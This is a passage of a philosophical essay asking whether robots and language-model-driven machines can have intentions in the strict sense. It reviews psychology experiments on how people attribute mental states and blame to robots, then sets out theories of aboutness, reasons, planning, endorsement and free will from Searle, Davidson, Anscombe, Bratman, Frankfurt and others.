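| How far it was under Ellis's control (all eight) | 4.61 | 4.08 |
| How plausible it was that Ellis burned the cake because of a conscious goal | 1.4 | 2.3 |

Overall, the students found the robot's behaviour as intentional as the woman's. They also rated seven kinds of cause for each behaviour, including goals, passing states and personality. Thellman and colleagues report that the ratings for the woman and the robot did not differ significantly in 46 of 58 comparisons. Seven causes for eight behaviours would make 56 comparisons, so one of these figures must be slightly wrong. Most of the significant differences concerned goals and personality.

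According to the article's results section, the students found three of the four undesirable behaviours less intentional in the robot, but according to the discussion, they found them more intentional. The averages support the discussion, because the robot scored lower on the desirable behaviours but the same overall, so it must have scored higher on the undesirable ones. The ratings for the burnt cake also support the discussion. Perhaps people are slower to assume that a machine has had an accident.

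A bigger problem is that the wording of the captions implied some of the answers. One caption was "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner", and lying is intentional by definition. A student who rated the robot's lie as intentional may only have been going by the meaning of the word "lie". Thellman and colleagues also admit that students may have understood "intentional" differently when the picture showed a robot. They had left the word undefined to avoid influencing the answers.

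Explanations in people's own words avoid some of these difficulties. A speaker can give a reason with or without mentioning a mental state, and the choice can be revealing. A visitor might say that the robot turned back "because it thought the corridor was blocked", or just "because the corridor was blocked". De Graaf and Malle (2019), in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, compared explanations of human and robot behaviours that were equally surprising, intentional and desirable.

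In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) summarise the findings as showing that people spontaneously explained the behaviour of both humans and robots by beliefs and desires, but mentioned needs and wants less often for robots. So people use mental descriptions even when no questionnaire has suggested them. They seem more comfortable with the idea that a robot has information than that it wants anything, which is a difficulty for the ascriptive version, since an intention involves more than information.

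### Whether people mean it literally

Thellman and colleagues distinguish describing a robot in mental terms from believing that it has a mind. They give the example of someone watching a Donald Duck film, who understands that Donald is angry and wants his pancakes back without believing that he exists. Datteri (2025) makes the same distinction in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, and notes that few experiments have explicitly set out to study whether people believe that robots' minds exist.

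People are more sceptical about robot minds when researchers ask them directly. Stuart and Kneer describe work by Jaime Banks, who gave people standard tests of how they attribute mental states. When a robot and a person behaved in the same way and had similar gaze and voice, participants attributed mental states to them equally. But when Banks asked whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60% said no. Some participants probably described the robot in mental terms that they would not have defended as literally true.

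Stuart and Kneer looked for this kind of retreat in an experiment with 513 people in the United States. Participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was either an employee, a company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". The story also varied in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether anyone fell ill, and each person read one of the twelve versions.

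Participants then rated four statements on the same screen: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in inverted commas), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. If people credit robots with knowledge only figuratively, they should prefer "knew" in inverted commas or "had information" when Jarvis is a robot. Stuart and Kneer found no significant sign of this. They conclude that people mean it literally when they say a robot knows something.

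That conclusion is too strong. In the versions where participants agreed that the robot knew, the sentence "Jarvis knows this" had just appeared in the story, so they may have been accepting what they were told. Agreeing that Jarvis had information also doesn't retract the claim that it knew, because whoever knows something also has the information. And participants were about as willing to say that the company knew as that the robot did. Some of them may believe that a company literally knows things, but it seems at least as likely that they were using "know" loosely for both.

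Brain scans have not resolved the ambiguity in people's words, because their results conflict. Stuart and Kneer cite a study of 20 people in which activity in the regions usually involved in thinking about other minds increased as the partner became more human-like, from a computer through two kinds of robot to a person. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, a 2020 review, describes another study in which only human partners activated these regions. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke point out that one negative result of this kind came from games of rock-paper-scissors, which may give people little reason to think about a partner's mind.

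This conflict is part of a wider one. *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 experiments and found that what people say about robots sometimes disagrees with what their own behaviour or brain activity suggests. In general, people attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to human beings, though this seems to depend on whether the machine interacts socially. Attribution also depends on the robot's appearance and behaviour, and on the age and motivation of the person judging it.

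### Blame and the intention to harm

The experiment with the potato-field story was mainly about blame. Participants judged the pollution equally wrong whether an employee, a company or a robot had caused it. Blame depended most on whether Jarvis had known about the pollution. His knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in the answers that the other factors left unexplained, while the kind of agent accounted for about 4%.

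The robot received somewhat less blame than the employee in most versions, and the gap was clear when people fell ill. Oddly, participants who read that the robot knew about the pollution blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did. The evidence for this effect is thin, since it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047) and was not significant in the versions where the robot did not know. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are victims, people look for a human to hold responsible.

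None of this establishes that people thought the robot polluted the water intentionally. Stuart and Kneer list a question about that in the preprint, but they report no result for it in the main text and omit the question from the published version. The closest measure they report is whether participants agreed that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the groundwater. On average, participants disagreed for all three kinds of agent. This makes sense, because Jarvis used the fertiliser to grow more potatoes and the pollution was a side effect.

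Lying is better evidence, because a lie requires an intention to deceive. According to Stuart and Kneer, an experiment by Kneer found that people were as willing to attribute deceptive intentions to a robot as to a human, and about as willing to blame it for lying. In another experiment, however, people agreed that a picture made by an AI system could be art but would not credit the system with artistic intentions.

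Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, reused the potato-farming scenario with 347 participants to find out what a robot needs before people will blame it. This time, every version of Jarvis was a robot that used the fertiliser despite being aware of a 20% risk of pollution. The simplest version had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but none of pollution or human health. The middle version had concepts of pollution and human health, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced version also had something like emotions, and had learned "distress" from running low on battery.

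Participants were much less inclined to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people at risk, and they blamed it less. The robot's abilities accounted for about 35% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the answers about knowledge and 13% in the answers about blame. Adding emotions made no significant difference. Participants rated all three robots' actions as about equally wrong, so people apparently think a machine can do something wrong without being much to blame for it.

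Kneer and Stuart conclude that a robot's ability to think about other minds makes people willing to blame it. But the middle robot gained that ability along with the concept of pollution, and without that concept a robot can hardly know that it might pollute anything. Testing a robot that had the concept but no grasp of other minds would have separated the two explanations. Kneer and Stuart also say that people shift blame from the company to the robot as the robot becomes more advanced, but the drop in the company's blame narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

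Other experiments that Stuart and Kneer review had mixed results. Bertram Malle and colleagues found that roughly 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents for breaking moral norms. In dilemmas about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, people tended to blame humans more for acting and machines more for failing to act. *Who is responsible?* (2025) argues that such reactions are intuitive and rarely come from long reflection. If so, how much a participant blames a robot may be a poor guide to what she would say it intended after reflection.

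### Machines that hold conversations

iCub and Ellis appeared in still photographs and Jarvis only in a story, and all three experiments date from before the release of ChatGPT. They are findings about what people made of the robots of that time, or of robots they had imagined. Stuart and Kneer suspected that some participants might be picturing "super futuristic" machines.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, in which most of a representative sample of Americans attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. More frequent users attributed more. Using ChatGPT may have made people more inclined to see a mind in it, or people who already saw one may have enjoyed using it more. Following the same people over time could help distinguish these explanations, and *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*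 (2026) includes a plan for such a study, with a matched human comparison.

How a machine is introduced also affects how people judge its mental capacities. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants watched different videos about language models. One explained the mechanism that generates the text, while another described the models as possible companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated the models on 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. As the title states, the companion framing changed the ratings. Since the models were the same, such ratings must partly reflect the introduction.

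ChatGPT has no body, so these results may not carry over to robots. But *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that, as a rule of thumb, people treat anything that produces fluent, responsive language as if it had a mind. If so, a hospital robot that explained its detour aloud would attract more mental descriptions than a silent one, even if both used the same route planner. People might still not treat it as a person. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) describes the brain's response to irony from an AI system as only a partial intentional stance.

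### From people's answers to Sullins's test

Sullins's test requires that an observer be *forced* to explain the robot's behaviour by an intention to do good or harm. The experiments show only that many people are willing to explain some robots' behaviour in mental terms. In the iCub study, every story came with a mechanical explanation, so participants who chose the mental one could have chosen the mechanical one instead. Most of iCub's behaviour was also too trivial to involve good or harm.

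Stuart and Kneer report a study by Shank and DeSanti in which participants who received information about an AI system's algorithm saw more of a mind in it and blamed it more. This counts against the suspicion that people ascribe intentions to a robot only because they don't know how it works. If they did, explaining the mechanism should make the ascriptions fade. However, an account of an algorithm may simply make a machine sound cleverer. In a better experiment, researchers would tell only one of two groups of nurses the hospital robot's rule about call buttons. They would then compare how well each group predicts the robot's next stop, and check whether the informed nurses still say that it wants to help.

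No answers people gave in such an experiment could show that a robot has intentions in the strict sense. The students could rate how intentional the robot Ellis's baking was even if it never baked a cake, and Jarvis does not exist. Participants would have given the same answers if the robot in the photographs had been running a different program or had been switched off.

Followers of Dennett judge mental descriptions of a robot by how well they predict its behaviour, but participants in the experiments with iCub, Ellis and Jarvis were never asked to predict what the robot would do next.

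## What intention requires in the strict philosophical sense

Philosophers who doubt that robots act intentionally in the strict sense have different reasons. Some think that nothing in a robot is about anything unless a person interprets it. Others care more about what causes an action, what the agent knows about it, how firmly the agent keeps to its plans, or whether the agent endorses the desires it acts on. Most of these ideas come from work on human action, so applying them to a machine takes some interpretation.

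Two hospital robots serve as test cases. The *planning robot* works much as Shakey did, with a map, a goal formula and a program that replans if something blocks the way. In the *language-model robot*, a large language model receives the nurse's request and the camera images, then writes some reasoning and the next step in English. A second network receives that step and moves the wheels. When a parked bed blocks the east corridor, both robots take the west one. The language-model robot also writes a line such as "The bed is blocking the east corridor, so I will go west."

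### Aboutness without an interpreter

The ward number in the planning robot's memory stands for room 12 because an engineer decided it would. Its aboutness is *derived*, meaning it comes from the people who made, use or interpret the symbol. A nurse's thought about room 12 doesn't seem to depend on anyone else in this way, so many philosophers say it has *original* aboutness.

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program can never give a computer original aboutness. He was responding to some researchers' claim that a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood the short stories it answered questions about. Given a story in which a man in a restaurant gets a badly burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story never says so.

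Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a lot of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. People outside send in more of it, along with rules in English that tell him which symbols to send back, identifying them only by shape. He doesn't know that the writing consists of background information, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he sends back are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

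The argument applies easily to the planning robot, whose planner matches the shape of "room 12" against other shapes. If an engineer replaced the label with "Q7" everywhere in the software, the robot would still drive to the same door. Nobody wrote the language model's rules by hand, but a person could in principle do its arithmetic with pencil and paper without learning what a corridor is.

Unlike the computer in the thought experiment, both robots have sensors and wheels. Searle responds to this objection by imagining the room inside a robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He could steer the robot around a bed without knowing the bed was there. In his view, the camera only gives him more symbols to handle.

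The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that this shows only that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong connection between a robot and the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that he thought it a fallacy to conclude that no other connection would work. The encyclopedia also describes a giant robot that smashes up much of Tokyo while Searle sits inside it, following his rule book. Searle isn't guilty of the damage, because he isn't the one doing it. By the same reasoning, his failure to understand Chinese may be little evidence of what the robot understands.

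Fodor, Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and others hold that a state is about something because of its causal connections to that thing. On such theories, it doesn't matter whether the state is in a brain or a computer, or whether anyone interprets it. When a bed blocks the corridor, the planning robot's sensors change an entry in its map, and that entry changes the robot's route. On the simplest theory of this kind, the entry is therefore about the bed.

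The simplest theory, that an entry is about whatever causes it, can't account for mistakes. Sunlight on a polished floor might produce the same entry as a bed. The entry would then be about beds or sunlight, and the robot would never be wrong. To count the sunlight case as an error, we have to say what the entry is *supposed* to indicate. The engineers decided that for the planning robot, so its aboutness seems to be derived after all.

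Dennett thinks human beings are in the same position. One of his examples is a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Someone ships it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight. If the new owners chose the machine to detect that coin, the state that used to mean "quarter" now means the Panamanian coin, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

Dennett also imagines someone who wants to sleep until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect her body in the meantime. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans she could never foresee. If its aboutness is only derived, because she built it to serve her interests, then ours is derived too, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes. He concludes that all aboutness is derived, so robots don't lack a kind that we have.

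But natural selection has no thoughts, so it has no aboutness to pass on. A map is about a hospital because its makers were thinking of the hospital, and our species had no such maker. Original aboutness seems instead to have arisen from something that had none. That would still support the case for robot intention, because a process similar to selection might produce original aboutness in a machine.

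On Dretske's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a state has genuine content only if it has the right history of selection or learning. Most machines lack such a history, as does Swampman, an imagined exact copy of a person produced by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. On this account, their states therefore have no genuine content. But a machine that learned could apparently acquire the right history.

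The language-model robot has an advantage here, because its internal states formed during training and no engineer assigned them a meaning. But it learned most of its vocabulary from text people wrote, so a critic can say that its aboutness derives from theirs. Training in real corridors, where a mistake about an obstacle leads to a collision, would weaken that objection.

Fodor also argued, against Dretske, that no sharp line separates the period in which a state acquires its meaning from the period in which it can be wrong. Many language models do have such a line, because their developers stop changing the network before releasing it. Still, it would be odd for the release date to determine what a thought is about.

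Searle says that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think. He denies only that a program is enough. But he doesn't say which powers matter, so nobody can check whether a robot has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that natural selection acts on behaviour, so if a system without understanding could behave just as well, it is hard to see why understanding evolved.

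Searle would also share the suspicion that an observer who feels forced to ascribe intentions to a robot doesn't know how it works. He agrees that if a robot behaved enough like a person, we couldn't resist treating its states as being about things, but he thinks we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did.

### Action caused in the right way by a reason

Suppose a nurse has two reasons for walking to the pharmacy. She has to collect some medicine, and she would enjoy seeing a friend who works there, but she goes only for the medicine. Both reasons would justify the trip, so justification alone can't make the medicine her reason for going. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson argued that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. Many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According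 to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus.

Davidson, as quoted by Di Nucci, defines a reason of this kind as a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property, together with a belief that the action has that property. The planning robot has close counterparts of both, with its goal formula serving as the attitude and its map as the belief. Together they cause the robot to turn into the west corridor, and changing either could change the route. Anyone who accepts the formula as a real desire and the map as a real belief has good grounds for saying that the robot acts for a reason.

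An intentional action must also be caused in the right way. In Davidson's 1973 example, retold by Brewer, an exhausted climber is holding her partner on a rope. She is desperate to be rid of the weight and the danger, and suddenly realises that letting go would achieve this. The thought so unnerves her that her grip loosens and he falls. Her desire and belief caused what they gave her a reason to do, but she didn't drop him intentionally.

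Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what the right way is. Some philosophers don't see this as a problem, and the full title of *On deviant causal chains* says there is "no need for a general criterion".

A robot can go wrong much as the climber did. Suppose the planning robot works out that it should turn left into the west corridor. The calculation overheats its processor, a safety circuit trips, and the fault makes the wheels turn left. The goal and the map have caused the turn the robot had planned, but an engineer would record a malfunction. She could prove it by setting a goal that required a right turn and an equally long calculation, because the faulty robot would turn left again.

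In a working robot, the plan guides the wheels all the way round the corner, so a different plan would have produced a different movement. *Intentional agency* (O'Brien, 2019) mentions a similar demand in theories of human action, that mental states should guide a movement as it unfolds as well as cause it. The climber's desire did not guide her fingers. On this point, the distinction between acting for a reason and merely being moved by one is easier to test in a robot than in a person.

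It is harder to tell why the language-model robot turned. The line about the bed gives a good reason, but the robot might have gone west anyway, perhaps because most routes in its training data went that way. Engineers could test this by changing the line to say that the east corridor was clear. If the robot still went west, the original line was probably a rationalisation. People rationalise too, so this would show that the robot had given the wrong reason, but not that it had no reason.

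Most people also expect an intentional action to involve skill. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, describes a beginner at darts who aims at the bullseye with every throw, hits it once and then misses twice. Her intention caused the hit, but we might call it luck. Robots do well on this condition, since a robot that reaches the right door every day does not do so by luck.

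Some philosophers object that Davidson's picture leaves out the agent, because it describes only one event causing another. O'Brien illustrates the worry with a computer that has a desire-like state. In certain conditions, there is an 80% chance that the computer suppresses this state and a 20% chance that the state leads to action. The computer's designer hasn't determined which will happen, but the computer doesn't clearly control it either.

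Defenders of the causal view reply that a person's desires are already her own, and that a richer account of her psychology would remove much of the worry. If that reply works for people, anyone who thinks the robot lacks an agent has to say what else its psychology needs.

### Knowing what one is doing without observing it

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. A nurse walking to the pharmacy knows where she is going without watching her feet. If a colleague asks why she is ringing a bell and she says she didn't know she was, she wasn't ringing it intentionally.

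Anscombe's best-known example is a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has taken margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. If the man's own list says "butter", the mistake is in what he did, and he can't put it right by changing the word. Anscombe thought a person's knowledge of their own intentional actions is like the shopping list.

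The planning robot's stored plan also works like the shopping list. If a wheel slips and the robot drifts off course, the program corrects the movement and leaves the plan unchanged. The robot can also report "going west" without consulting its camera, by reading out the current step. Bridewell suggests that we might require only that software be able to report which intentions it is carrying out at a particular time.

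He explains why awareness matters with the story of Amelia, who means to give her old winter coat to charity. She can't find it, so she gives up and takes a box of other things to the donation centre. Her mother has already put the coat in the box. Amelia intends to give the coat away and does, but she isn't aware that she is doing so.

A sceptic will object that reading out a stored line isn't knowledge, which is fair if the line isn't about anything for the robot. The language-model robot has a further problem, because when someone asks what it is doing, the model may infer an answer from the written record of its earlier steps, as the detective would. If an engineer had slipped a false step into the record, the model might explain that step too. Its answer would meet Anscombe's condition only if it came from the same state that was guiding the wheels.

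Davidson thought the condition was too strict for people. A man who presses hard on a pad to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is coming out, yet if it does, he has made ten copies intentionally. A robot unsure whether it would reach room 12 could likewise be going there intentionally.

Anscombe also held that an action is intentional only under certain descriptions. In Bridewell's example, someone reaches for a book and knocks over a cup of coffee. The movement is intentional as reaching for the book but not as knocking over the cup. The planning robot's formula has terms for medicine and room 12 but not for pain, so at most the robot intentionally delivers the medicine. It doesn't intentionally relieve the patient's pain, even if the medicine does so. The language-model robot might well write that the patient in room 12 is in pain and needs the tablets. If that line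 meant something to the robot and guided what it did, one could argue that the robot also intended to help.

### Plans that constrain later choices

Michael Bratman based his theory of intention on the fact that people have too little time to think everything through when they act, so they settle some things in advance. Bridewell explains that, for Bratman, an intention stores the result of earlier deliberation and commits the person to it, so that the person and others can plan around it. For example, someone who has decided to walk to the bakery can already plan on a sandwich for tomorrow's lunch, but not on bringing home more than she can carry.

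On this view, an intention is a different kind of state from a desire. A nurse can reasonably want both to go home at three and to stay for the three o'clock medicine round. She can't reasonably intend to do both if she believes she can do only one.

Suppose the planning robot has accepted the three o'clock round. At ten to three, a porter asks it to take some linen to another building, which would take twenty minutes. The robot schedules the errand for later because it conflicts with the round. Its earlier commitment has constrained a later choice, as Bratman describes. Engineers can build this behaviour with belief-desire-intention software, so this is probably the easiest of the strict conditions for a robot to meet, at least functionally.

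Bridewell warns that words such as "intention" mean less in such software than they do in everyday life. If we know someone's plans, we can predict which objects and events will matter to her. A nurse on her way to the pharmacy will notice a sign on the door saying that it has closed for stocktaking. A robot on the same errand may ignore the sign unless an engineer has connected its plans to what it perceives. Gomez and colleagues built a robot with such a connection, which checks for observations that bear on its goal.

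The language-model robot's commitment may exist only as a line of text. If the software deletes old text to make room for new, the robot can lose its intention without reconsidering it. A model that gives too much weight to the latest request might also set off with the linen. Designers can prevent both failures with a separate program that keeps the list of tasks and rejects conflicting ones. The commitment then belongs to the whole robot and not to the language model, just as a person's commitments may depend partly on her diary.

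### Endorsing one's own desires

A drug addict who buys and takes a drug does so on purpose, even if he hates his craving. Harry Frankfurt used this case in 1971 to distinguish ordinary desires from desires about which desires to act on. The unwilling addict wants the drug, but he also wants to act on a different desire. Frankfurt called a creature with no desires of this second kind a *wanton*. A wanton may be clever at getting what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

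Frankfurt's condition concerns what makes someone a person with a will of her own, not what makes an action intentional, since the addict and even a wanton can act intentionally. But some philosophers think the strict sense requires more than purposeful action. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, reports that computer scientists use "agent" for any system that turns inputs from its surroundings into actions, even if someone else sets its goals, while philosophers typically expect an agent to set its own goals after deliberating about them.

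The planning robot is a wanton because it pursues whatever goal formula it receives and has no attitude towards doing so. An engineer could add a second program that ranks the robot's goals, so that delivering medicine overrides recharging. But she would have written the ranking too, so it is hard to see why it should count as the robot's own when the original goal did not.

The same difficulty affects Frankfurt's account of people. Gary Watson objected that a desire about desires is just another desire, so it needs a further source of authority. A nurse's upbringing may have given her both her wish to help patients and her approval of that wish. If her approval still counts as her own, an outside origin doesn't by itself disqualify the robot's ranking.

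If someone asked the language-model robot whether it endorsed its aim of helping patients, it would probably say yes. That answer is poor evidence of endorsement, because the training that gave it the aim could also have taught it to approve of the aim. Better evidence would come from conflicts that its training didn't cover. If the robot consistently resisted tendencies because they clashed with ones it had endorsed, the endorsement would at least affect its behavior.

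### Why there is no single standard

An agent can meet some of these conditions and fail others, and no single order runs from the easiest to the hardest. The planning robot meets Bratman's functional conditions but fails Searle's, because its symbols mean something only to its makers and users. A dog may meet Searle's, since he ascribes genuine mental states to dogs on the grounds that their behaviour makes no sense otherwise and they are made of similar stuff to us. Yet few people think that a dog plans its week or disapproves of its own appetites. The climber's thoughts are about her partner and the rope, and she presumably has plans and values, but she still didn't let go intentionally.

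The philosophers also disagree with one another. Anscombe denied that a mental cause makes an action intentional, and Davidson denied that the agent always has to know what she is doing. Bratman rejected the idea that intentions are only desires and beliefs. So there is no one agreed test behind Sullins's claim that a robot's actions need not be intentional in a philosophically rigorous way. A sceptic who replies that the robot isn't *really* acting intentionally has to say which test it has failed.

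One could argue that aboutness is the more basic requirement, since a commitment has to be about something. On that view, the planning robot only imitates something that meets Bratman's condition. Anyone who thinks the right causal connections are enough for aboutness would not call this imitation. Much of the disagreement over whether robots have intentions stems from this older disagreement about how anything can be about something.

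### Acting with less than a full intention

Most of the theories above describe adult human beings, but a cat stalking a pigeon seems to be acting too. O'Brien looks for a category that includes the cat and leaves out simpler creatures. She starts with a bee that senses nectar and keeps trying to fly to it despite ample evidence that it can't get past a barrier. The bee has information about the nectar, but that information triggers the flight directly. She suggests that an intentional agent must respond flexibly to obstacles and revise its information rationally. It also needs desires, or something like them, and some independence from any desires its biology or its designer gave it.

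O'Brien describes a cat that breaks off its hunt when a large dog appears, then lies down in the sun and waits to see whether the dog will move on. She supposes that the cat doesn't weigh up its options or judge that continuing the hunt would be a mistake. She contrasts it with a hungry child who reaches for an apple, notices her friend frowning, and decides to leave it because it belongs to the friend. Only the child recognises a reason as a reason, but O'Brien is inclined to count both as intentional agents.

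By these standards, the planning robot is much closer to the cat than to the bee. It updates its map, gives up a route that no longer works and finds another. It is less clearly independent of its designer, since its goals come from outside and it can't set them aside. Adding a random element wouldn't make it more independent, because the robot wouldn't control the random outcomes.

O'Brien tentatively proposes that an agent must also have conscious experience, and that how things look and feel to it must help guide what it does. A robot may never meet this requirement. She thinks such experience may be what unites cats, children and adults as agents, but she allows that there may be artificial agents that feel nothing.

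Other philosophers set the lower limit for agency with machines in mind. Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards, satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. He thinks that those that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead even act for reasons, in a certain sense. Leonard Dung treats agency as a profile of several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and acting for reasons. The planning robot would score well on goal-directedness and poorly on some of the others.

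Accounts of minimal agency make it unreasonable to deny that a robot is an agent merely because it doesn't deliberate or criticise itself, since a cat may not do so either. These accounts may still require an agent's internal states to be about something. A cat's awareness of a pigeon is about the pigeon regardless of how an observer interprets the cat, and it is still unclear whether a robot has any states that are about something in this way.

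### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

Schank's programmers wrote their program by hand, and it rarely surprised them once they had removed the errors, but a language model can produce pages that its developers did not anticipate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 conversation in which ChatGPT said that it understood English. When the questioner raised the Chinese Room, ChatGPT agreed that the argument applied to it and said that it didn't truly understand meaning. The two answers contradict each other, but neither is much evidence of whether it understands, since ChatGPT could have picked up both from human writing.

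The encyclopedia entry also suggests that if machines come to use language as well as people in every context, nobody will be able to test whether they really understand it, and real understanding will no longer matter to the purposes for which we use language. Searle had already answered a similar point in 1980, saying that the problem was what we attribute to others when we say they have mental states, rather than how we know they have them.

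Whether a language model has *beliefs* depends heavily on the theory of content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one family of theories on which an internal state represents kiwis because of its links to other states, such as those for "bird" and "flightless". A language model has a vast number of such links. The case for its having beliefs is weaker on theories that require a causal connection to actual kiwis, because its connection runs through people who saw kiwis and wrote about them. The language-model robot has a more direct connection to beds and corridors through its camera.

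A belief also has to guide what its owner does. The map that Arghal and colleagues read from a language model's internal activity carried information about the maze, but this does not show that the model used the map as a belief.

Some philosophers identify a system's beliefs and desires by asking which ones would best make sense of its behaviour. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use this approach, called interpretationism, to ask what ChatGPT wants. It resembles Dennett's intentional stance, which works well for chess programs.

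The method is harder to apply to a language model because the model can play many roles. The same network might control a delivery robot and later play a character who wants to beat a patient at chess. Some of Searle's critics argue that if a program creates a mind, the mind need not be the computer's, just as a character in a video game is not the machine that runs the game. In that case, the wish to reach room 12, if there is one, might belong to the robot or to a character the model produces, rather than to the model itself.

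## Whether a robot's will could be free at every level of abstraction

Even if the hospital robot really does wish to reach room 12, some philosophers would deny that it acts intentionally in the strict sense, on the grounds that its will isn't free. Sullins had a very strong version of this condition in mind when he wrote that a robot's will need not be "free on all levels of abstraction". He doesn't explain the phrase, but a level of abstraction is a choice of which features to observe. Presumably, then, a will is free on all levels if no description of the agent, however detailed, would show something other than its will fixing its choices.

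A nurse decides to answer the call from room 12 before the one from room 9. A colleague who describes her decision by her reasons and plans finds that nothing forced her to make it. A neuroscientist who describes the same decision by the activity of her neurons may find that this activity had already determined where she would go. If so, her will is free at the colleague's level of abstraction but not at the neuroscientist's, and she fails the condition that it be free at every level.

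She could object that her neurons are not separate from her will, because her will consists of what they do. This is reasonable for the moment of decision. But if determinism is true, her choice is also fixed under a description that includes events before her birth, and her will had no part in those events.

Indeterminism would not make a person's will free at the physical level. A physicist might find events in the person's brain that nothing fixed in advance, but at that level they would be chance events, not acts of will. Requiring freedom at every level is therefore stricter than most accounts of free will, including many incompatibilist ones. An incompatibilist can call a choice free if nothing fixed it beforehand and the person made it for her own reasons, without expecting to find her will at the level of particles. The philosopher Christian List points out in *Can AI systems have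 free will?* (2024) that courts require much less. A judge who distinguishes a planned crime from the harm a sleepwalker does by accident doesn't require the criminal to have broken the laws of nature or shaped his whole character.

### PERI and the globe

Bringsjord argues that robots can never be moral agents, using the example of PERI, a robot in his laboratory. PERI holds a globe, and its program makes it either keep hold, which represents a morally good action, or let go, which represents a bad one. As Sullins reports the argument, the program alone determines what PERI does, and people wrote the program. Simon (2020), in *A Lack Intentionality of and Free Will in Robots*, adds that PERI can't choose an action on the grounds that it is moral, because the people who control the robot make that decision.

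The programmers could make PERI less predictable by having the program draw a random number from 1 to 100 and drop the globe if the number is 100. PERI would then surprise its programmers about once in a hundred runs, but it would no more choose to drop the globe than a lottery machine chooses its numbers. So Bringsjord presents a dilemma in which PERI doesn't make the choice in either case, since the programmers made it if the program determines what PERI does, and nobody made it if chance does.

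The point about chance is strongest when the final choice is random. A hospital robot could instead use chance only to generate unusual routes, then compare them and take the one that best served its goal. However, its standard for comparing them would still come from its program, so Bringsjord could return to his point about programmers.

That point combines two claims, that the program fixes the action and that the programmers chose it. Both are true of PERI. But when a chess program beats its author, the winning move surprises the author, who didn't choose it, even though the program may contain no random element. Bringsjord can drop the claim about programmers and argue only that something other than the machine's will fixed the move. This argument is better, but it no longer depends on anything specific to machines.

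Simon describes a second experiment, about a kind of robotic free will in which a robot's actions match those that are "provably advisable". Such a robot would have a reason for what it did, but the proof would fix its action as firmly as PERI's program does. Joseph Emile Nadeau, whose view Sullins reports, thinks that being governed by proofs is what makes an agent free. He holds that an action is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it, and that only an agent that runs on a strictly logical theorem prover can do that. He concludes that because human brains contain no such thing, robots built this way would be the first truly moral agents on earth. Sullins notes a possible reply at a higher level of abstraction, that anyone trained in logic has a theorem prover of sorts in her mind, even if there is none in her brain.

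### Whether people are any better off

Sullins answers Bringsjord that people are "no better off than PERI", because our beliefs, goals and desires are the products of culture, education, environment and brain chemistry. He calls socialisation a kind of programming, so an outside origin would disqualify us as well as PERI. He concludes that the robust free will Bringsjord demands is a "red herring" when the question is moral agency.

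The reply depends on the further premise that people are moral agents. Someone could accept everything Sullins says about upbringing and conclude that nobody is a moral agent. Free-will sceptics, as List describes them, hold that what we call free choices are no more under our control than reflexes. Most readers will grant that people are moral agents, and for them the reply works against the view that a fixed will is enough to disqualify a machine. Sullins says only that we *may* lack robust free will, and his reply doesn't show that nobody is free.

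It also doesn't show that robots are as free as people. PERI's program determines what PERI does, so two copies with the same program and inputs will do the same thing. Parents only influence their children, who can grow up to disagree with each other about almost everything. Sullins could answer that the children also differ in their genes, friends and brain chemistry, and that all of these together may determine what each child does. That may be true, but he would then be relying on determinism, which he doesn't argue for.

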